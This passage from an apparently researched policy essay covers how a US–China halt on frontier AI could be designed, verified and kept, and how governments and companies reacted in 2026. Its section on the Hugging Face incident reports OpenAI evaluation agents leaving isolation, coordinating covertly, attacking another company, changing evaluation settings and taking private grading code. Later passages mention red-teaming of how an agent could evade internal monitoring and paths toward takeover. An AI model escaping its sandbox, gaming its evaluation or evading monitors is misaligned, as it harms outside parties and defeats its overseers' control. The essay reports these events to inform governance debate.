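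Finke proposes imposing the limits first and working out the exit conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that would have to cover rogue AI, misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. When a condition was met, they would raise the compute limit in steps.

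Finke's plan reverses the default in MIRI's draft, where the limits stay until the Executive Council changes them. Either the United States or China could prolong MIRI's halt by refusing to agree to a change, whereas a refusal under Finke's plan could end the halt. Someone who expects alignment to take decades should prefer MIRI's rule. A government that fears being stuck in a pointless halt would find Finke's plan easier to sign, though its own developers might spend the fifth year preparing to race.

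Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about four months, so a shorter notice period would let members respond before the outsider finished building. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out. How well the chip controls work therefore also affects how firmly a treaty can bind its members.

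### Permission to resume

Suppose a halt has worked and a company believes it can now build a more capable system safely. It writes a safety case, which an international body has to judge. Carlsmith argues that the reviewers would learn secrets that the company's rivals want, because a convincing safety case has to explain how the company will train the model and why the training will work as intended. Some reviewers would come from competing countries, and what they learned could help those countries build the same system with less care. If the company left out the sensitive details, the reviewers might have no good reason to approve.

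An automated reviewer like the one Scher proposes would solve part of this, since it could report whether code breaks a rule and reveal nothing else. This would work better for enforcing a ban than for checking a safety case. A government might accept an automated report that a rival's code contains no forbidden method, but it would want to see the argument before accepting that a rival's superintelligence was safe. The government would also have to trust the AI reviewer.

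A proposal in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with read-only access to their messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without people. This means accepting that they would also learn most of what a spy would want to know. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it, goes further and makes research transparent during the pause. Safety case reviewers would then have no secrets to steal, but if the agreement collapsed, each side could use everything the other had learned.

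Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would examine a company's code and data on site and could not take copies away. The small training runs that the draft allows would offer little to steal, because developers may use only methods on an approved list. There would be more to steal when a developer wants to build a more capable system with new methods, which is also when permission matters most.

Raising the compute limit for everyone, as Finke suggests, would avoid some of these reviews. Governments would use published research to judge whether the whole field was ready, so no company would have to submit its own secrets. But a careless developer would get the higher limit at the same time as a careful one. Governments could require separate safety cases for the most dangerous steps, but those would need reviewers again.

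The remaining answer is a joint project, which MIRI lists among its conditions for lifting the halt. If the main powers built the next system together, none of them would need to hide it from the others. Finke notes that this would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that the project might become powerful compared with any single member country. If the treaty could not end until a particular country joined the project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

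## Whether rivals would keep to a moratorium, and for how long

A treaty between the United States and China would last only as long as both governments preferred keeping it to breaking it. Their preferences would depend on what each expected the other to do and on how soon a government that cheated could have the forbidden AI.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the story, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too. Both therefore inform, although both would be better off if neither did. If AI is like this, each country will race whatever its rival does, unless some outside penalty stops it.

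In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who stays, so each should go after the stag if confident enough that the other will help, and otherwise settle for the hare. Grace's weapon-building game became a stag hunt once she added a 50 percent chance of destroying everything.

Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence could be a stag hunt too. In his example, a government believes that the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. He doesn't assign values to the outcomes in which people survive. Suppose the government values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, a shared order at *s*, and an order its rival leads at *r*, which is less than 1. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even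 chance of being first. The table shows what each choice would be worth to the government under these assumptions.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.9*s* | 0.4*r* |
| Government rushes | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*r* |

If the rival holds back, restraint is better than rushing when 0.9*s* is more than 0.5, or *s* is more than about 0.56. A government that thinks a shared world is at least 60 percent as good as one it leads therefore has no reason to cheat a rival that is keeping its word. If the rival rushes, rushing is the better reply for any value of *r* up to 1. If both governments see things this way, it is stable for both to hold back or for both to rush, because in either case neither wants to change course alone.

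How confident the government needs to be that its rival will hold back depends on how much it values sharing power. With *s* at 0.75 and *r* at 0.25, restraint is the better choice if the government thinks the rival is more than 53 percent likely to hold back. With *s* at 0.6, it has to be more than 83 percent sure. Carlsmith warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling in a game like this. A government that announces that its rival will obviously cheat, and prepares to race, gives the rival a good reason to race too.

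If the danger is great enough, holding back could be better than rushing even when a rival rushes. In the example, extinction depends only on who builds first, but two rushed projects might each cause it. If their failures were independent, there would be a 20 percent chance (0.5 × 0.4) that both were safe. Rushing against a rival that rushes would then be worth 0.1 + 0.1*r*, less than holding back is worth whenever *r* is above one third. Two governments that believed this would both hold back without a treaty. However, AI developers use similar methods, so their projects would probably tend to fail together, and the second project would then add less danger.

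### If one side doubts the danger

Suppose the rival thinks the chance of extinction is only 5 percent if anyone builds superintelligence and 1 percent if both sides hold back. Suppose it also values an order it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.75 and an order led by the other side at 0.25. If the first government holds back, the rival gets 0.95 by rushing and about 0.74 by holding back, so it will rush. The first government still believes in the danger, but it now does better by rushing too, so doubt on one side is enough to turn a stag hunt into a race.

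The doubter might still want a treaty. If it expects an even race, it values the race at about 0.59, less than the 0.74 it would get if both sides held back. That puts it in a prisoner's dilemma, so it would sign an agreement that inspectors could enforce and break one that they couldn't. But if it expects to win nine times out of ten, it values the race at about 0.88 and won't sign any agreement. Carlsmith argues that a player like this is worse than one in a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

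Inspections can therefore both reassure and deter. If both governments fear extinction, they need inspections mainly for reassurance, and moderately good ones may be enough. A government that doubts the danger has to expect that cheating will be caught and have consequences. It may also have other reasons to join. Carlsmith notes that a country unworried about misalignment could still want to stop its rival from using AI to gain military supremacy, or to avoid a war over the attempt.

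### How fast a violator could catch up

A violator would probably have only a small part of the world's chips, since inspectors would be watching the rest. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and during a halt the frontier stands still. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, a violator with a fraction *f* of the compute behind the frontier models will match them after

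*h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a violator with 10 percent of the compute needs 3.3 halvings to make up the difference, which takes about 27 months. One with 1 percent needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. Ho and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a range of 17 to 47 months in the first case and 33 to 93 months in the second.

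Ho and colleagues' data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares their figure with two from 2025. Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, or a halving every 7.5 months. Both agree well with Ho and colleagues' figure. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the yearly improvement could be tenfold or more, and changing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold.

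The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models released between 2023 and 2025, it measures the yearly fall in the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of performance on a set of benchmarks. One way of averaging the results gives a 60-fold fall each year, and another gives 16-fold. Allowing for other evidence, its author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

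| Estimate | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 7.5 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| Epoch AI, if progress is tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, overall view | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |

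A reader objected that the 60-fold figure depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with less. When the author left both out, the higher average fell to 44-fold and the lower one stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted this but still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the reader's own forecast for the next year was about a 13-fold fall in training compute on the same measure, so the two disagreed more about what the number measures than about its size.

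The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI post measures how quickly followers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. Followers know that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. A violator during a halt would be a follower too, and could learn from the frozen frontier models. It could therefore reach the old frontier faster than the 2024 figure suggests, but distillation would help it much less in going further.

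A treaty can lower its limits as methods improve, and *The Closing Window* argues that it would have to. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban on training runs at 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed to train a given system halves every 8 months, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²³ after 27 months and 10²² after 53. By then, a cluster small enough to escape inspection under the draft could train it in about a week. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

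### Why a halt might slow this progress

All these figures come from years when the industry was growing quickly. Like Heninger, Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a halt. The catch-up time is proportional to the halving time, so if a halt cut the pace of progress in half, the violator with 10 percent of the compute would need 53 months instead of 27.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from researchers at MIT FutureTech, gives a reason to expect a larger effect. Some improvements save a greater share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. The researchers attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements: the switch from an older neural network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The compute used to train leading models grew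 about fourfold a year over the same period. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ideas saving a greater share of compute as training runs grew.

If this is right, a halt that stops training runs from growing would also stop much of the measured progress. It would especially hinder a secret project, because a small training run gains less from these methods than a large one. But the study concerns pretraining and relies partly on extrapolation. It provides little evidence about later stages of training, where methods that need little compute have recently made existing models much more capable.

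### Why AI-run research might speed it

AI now helps to develop its successors, and the best evidence of how much is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review, which took about 11 weeks, found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. It compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models, showed a speed-up of 1.9 times.

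METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of it, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

The evidence has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the causes could give others "a road map" for going faster. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Staff using the newest internal model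 said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal answers very little weight. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the finding.

If AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains as well, the halving time would fall from 8 months to 4, and the catch-up times from 27 and 53 months to 13 and 27. A secret project would probably get less help from AI than this, because Anthropic has far more compute for running AI researchers and testing their ideas. But the project could keep using whatever models existed when the halt began. *The Closing Window* points out that a model trained on 10,000 chips or more may run on a few, and that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

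This makes the starting date important, and governments might miss it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration of R&D. A government that planned to call a halt when AI began to speed up AI research could find out months late.

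### Gan's model of an agreement

Even a fast violator can be deterred if the other side has time to notice and respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how long that remains true in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper from November 2026. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it, which consider pausing together. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
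2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it. If they do so in time, the other country can restart its own program and the two race on the old terms. If they don't, the violator gains a decisive advantage.

In Gan's main example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, a successful violation at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while the other country successfully violates the agreement at 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race.

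Monitoring deters a violation if the violator is likely enough to be caught in time and end up in a race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which is no better than keeping the agreement once *p* reaches about 32 percent. Let *m* be the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a violation, and *w* the number of months in which a discovery would still be in time. Then *p* is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), and deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so the agreement needs more monitoring when there is less time to respond.

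Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. Cooperation can hold only if the least monitoring that deters is no more than the most that both will pay for:

0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056.

This means that *w* must be at least 6.89 months.

In the example, if the follower breaks the pause as soon as it begins, the leader has 12 months to respond, twice its six-month lead. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, so the follower slows down as it closes the gap and has less left to copy. But compute keeps doubling every six months while both countries pause, so a later violation would proceed faster. The time to respond falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. At month 18.9 it drops below 6.89 months,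 and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has broken the agreement and the capability gap hasn't changed.

### How much the 18.9 months depend on

Gan says this date is not a forecast. The values that the two countries put on survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a government can restart its program at once, and that overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily, is decisive in itself. In the example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than the best human scientists. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

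How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the assumed risks. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both sides pause and 40 percent if both race. Gan also tries figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather tolerate a violation than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation can hold from about month 6 to month 10. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days. Such an agreement works only if a race is dangerous enough to justify the cost of monitoring, but not so dangerous that nobody would dare to restart it.

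Deterrence is also a low standard when one violation could be fatal. A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating not worth the risk for a government that calculates correctly, but a government that tried anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. To reduce that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would pay for in the example.

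| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8, close to the end of the pause |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not half | Month 10.8 |
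| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't begin |

Reducing the cost of monitoring extends the agreement more than any other change, and it matters even more when the rivals have equal compute. At the start of the pause, a follower with the leader's compute but six months behind would need 4.4 months to catch up. That is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but long enough at half that cost. China has much less AI hardware than the United States today, so the situation is closer to Gan's main example. An agreement would be harder to sustain if China caught up in chips first.

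Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more by keeping the agreement and will pay for more monitoring. Better security at the leader's laboratories would also extend the initial 12 months, to almost 15 if it halved the rate at which ideas spread to the follower. The parties could also require faster detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

Growth in compute shortens the response time in the model, so the most direct remedy is to stop that growth. A cap on chip production or a hardwired pause would stop much of it. But Gan assumes that a country keeping the pause does no capability research at all, and research is the hardest part of a treaty for inspectors to check. Carlsmith fears that the race would continue through secret research. Each government might want both to stop looking for better algorithms, yet keep looking because it couldn't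 tell whether the other had stopped. Unless algorithmic progress ended by itself, it would limit how long a halt could last, and governments that foresaw this limit might cheat early or never sign.

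## Whether the parties who matter can agree

Within about two weeks in September 2026, company leaders, the American and Chinese presidents and the United Nations all considered whether to slow AI. Their answers and later actions are the best evidence so far of which terms each party would accept. The most widely signed proposal, from a year earlier, would allow superintelligence to be built only if there is agreement.

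### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a one-sentence statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

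Support is this broad partly because people could sign out of quite different fears. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. Proof that a superintelligence would obey its makers would satisfy some of these signers but leave others as worried as before.

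The statement does not specify who decides when its conditions are met. A survey of researchers is one option, but the result would depend on who was included. Staff at frontier companies know the systems best but stand to profit from them, while many other AI researchers have never worked on safety. Another option is a standing panel like the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, with Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair. If the panel's verdict could end a prohibition, governments would fight over its membership. A legislature could also decide, but that would turn the scientific test into a political one.

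The size of the minority that could keep the prohibition in place depends on what "broad" means. If the judges were 1,000 researchers and "broad" meant 90 percent, 101 doubters would be enough. If it meant two thirds, it would take 334. Either way, doubters can block the lifting of a prohibition once it exists, but the statement includes no way to stop enthusiasts from blocking its adoption. Enthusiasts who could not persuade the doubters might also get around their veto by choosing the judges.

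### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. By OpenAI's account, on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi's *AI #195*).

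Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, later said the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also reports an earlier intrusion. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files.

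Amodei was struck that agents in the July attack sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Paul Christiano helped invent one of the standard methods for training AI models and until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, with two main steps missing. The agents did not come to see people as obstacles, and they did not try to seize full control. A sceptic could fairly reply that those two steps are most of what makes a takeover frightening. But nobody intended the earlier steps either,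 so it is hard to count on these two not happening.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The incident was one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
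2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step doesn't slow anything down by itself. It is meant to let outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

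Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This argument is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for governance. Officials could have spent 2023 working out how to track chips, inspect data centers and legalize safety talks between competitors, and none of that required a model that could deceive anyone. By the time Amodei saw a use for a slowdown, his industry was much richer and AI was speeding up AI research.

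### What the companies agreed to

The replies came within days. Altman agreed the same day and wrote that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. A week earlier, he had told his staff that the company might slow down, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path, Business Standard reports. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also backed outside auditors and wanted mechanisms to make the idea "more than just talk".

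Some of the groundwork for an agreement already existed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July.

The leaders endorsed pacing but meant different things by it, and they had not agreed on a speed. Hassabis linked it to the standards body he had already proposed. Musk repeated his idea that competitors should review one another's models before release. Nadella wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and to protect open models, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

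On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

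Dave Karpf, the media scholar who collected WIRED's failed predictions, objected to this arrangement before it began. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that power would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron until a huge fraud came to light.

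Karpf bases his argument on money and careers. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei can revise them whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf wants the government to set the rules and hold companies liable for harm.

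The first results are better than Karpf predicted. In November METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated its acceleration, which a captured auditor would not have reported. In October METR also described several ways that an agent inside OpenAI could avoid the company's monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). When METR began that red-teaming, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all of them for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

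Still, the evaluators can only provide information. They can't stop a training run, and Karpf quotes another critic who complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would make evaluators compulsory, which is much of what Karpf says is missing.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, because such agreements usually leave customers with less choice and higher prices. If AI companies promised one another to improve their models more slowly, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if their concern for safety was sincere. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied on 13 September that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

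Five days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Altman seems right about anything a company can do alone, such as inviting evaluators or delaying its own model. The waiver matters for Amodei's second step, in which companies would accept a shared limit. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make a government lawsuit less likely, but customers could still sue. The companies also need this help from an administration that rejects the purpose of the talks.

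### Models kept coming

On 9 November Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which did at least as well as a professional on 41.3 percent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark. By Anthropic's figures, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 percent. Nine days later Google DeepMind, whose chairman had praised Amodei's essay, released its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

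Releases mostly reflect earlier decisions, because companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. Decisions about new training runs are better evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-September. Anthropic has postponed its next run until January. These delays are short compared with the year or two Amodei hopes for, and either company can end its own at any time.

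### Trump's refusal

The day after the essay appeared, reporters asked President Trump about it in Ireland. He conceded that some guardrails were possible but said that the United States led China and had to keep its lead, "because whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and called the danger a hoax. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes him asking when industry leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

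David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the companies wanted rules that would protect them from newer rivals, and that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is a fair challenge to a company that is well ahead, but Sacks ignores the competitive pressure on the others.

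Members of Congress did not divide neatly by party. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that hurried regulation could give China an advantage, but also wanted to meet industry leaders and agree on safeguards. The Democrat Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs a key Senate committee, discussed legislation on catastrophic risks, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. The month ended with the White House accord, under which companies regulate themselves.

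Trump's estimate of the American lead helps explain his position. In late September he put it at a year or more, while Amodei estimated six to twelve months. In the terms of the stag hunt, Trump doubts the danger and expects to win, so he has little reason to accept mutual restraint.

### China's reaction

The Chinese government's first response was hostile. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports Bloomberg's finding that senior executives in China's AI industry had generally not called for a slowdown.

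The accusation had some basis. Amodei had asked for an eventual agreement with China and, in the same essay, for tighter limits on Chinese access to chips. He thinks the limits make it safe for American companies to slow down. A Chinese official can read the plan as an offer to freeze the race while the United States is ahead, much as the Soviet Union read the Baruch Plan.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that although Amodei's proposal was rejected, Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. China's internet regulator issued an updated safety framework that calls for monitoring whether AI might develop beyond human control.

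In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The post also reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". China's government and companies may therefore be moving in different directions, as they are in the United States, although there it is the companies that are asking for restraint.

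### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House announced the same terms. The incident channel doesn't require either country to slow AI development, but it could be useful if, say, escaped American agents attacked a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

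Before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share technology with China while America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

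The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". No written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and the US government tightened its chip controls again that same week.

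Even so, Trump's language had changed since September, when he called the danger a hoax. By 19 November, Fox News had reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the same Asian summit he still opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, so he may have meant very little by saying he wanted regulations.

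### The United Nations

World leaders met in New York the week of Xi's visit. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

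Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. None of these measures would slow development by itself. Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and France wanted an international framework. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, thought governments should build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

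The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. The phrase "human control" may be popular because it is as vague as "human dignity" was in the UN's declaration on cloning. A government can say it favors human control of AI whether it plans to license superintelligence, ban it or build it first.

Other states have more power over markets and supply chains than over the two leading governments. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to shut out AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The European Union already has some power to do this, and the Netherlands and Taiwan could restrict the supply of chips or the machines that make them. If those governments agreed on terms, they might affect the pace of development without waiting for a treaty, though they would risk a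 serious quarrel with Washington.

### Scientists and the public

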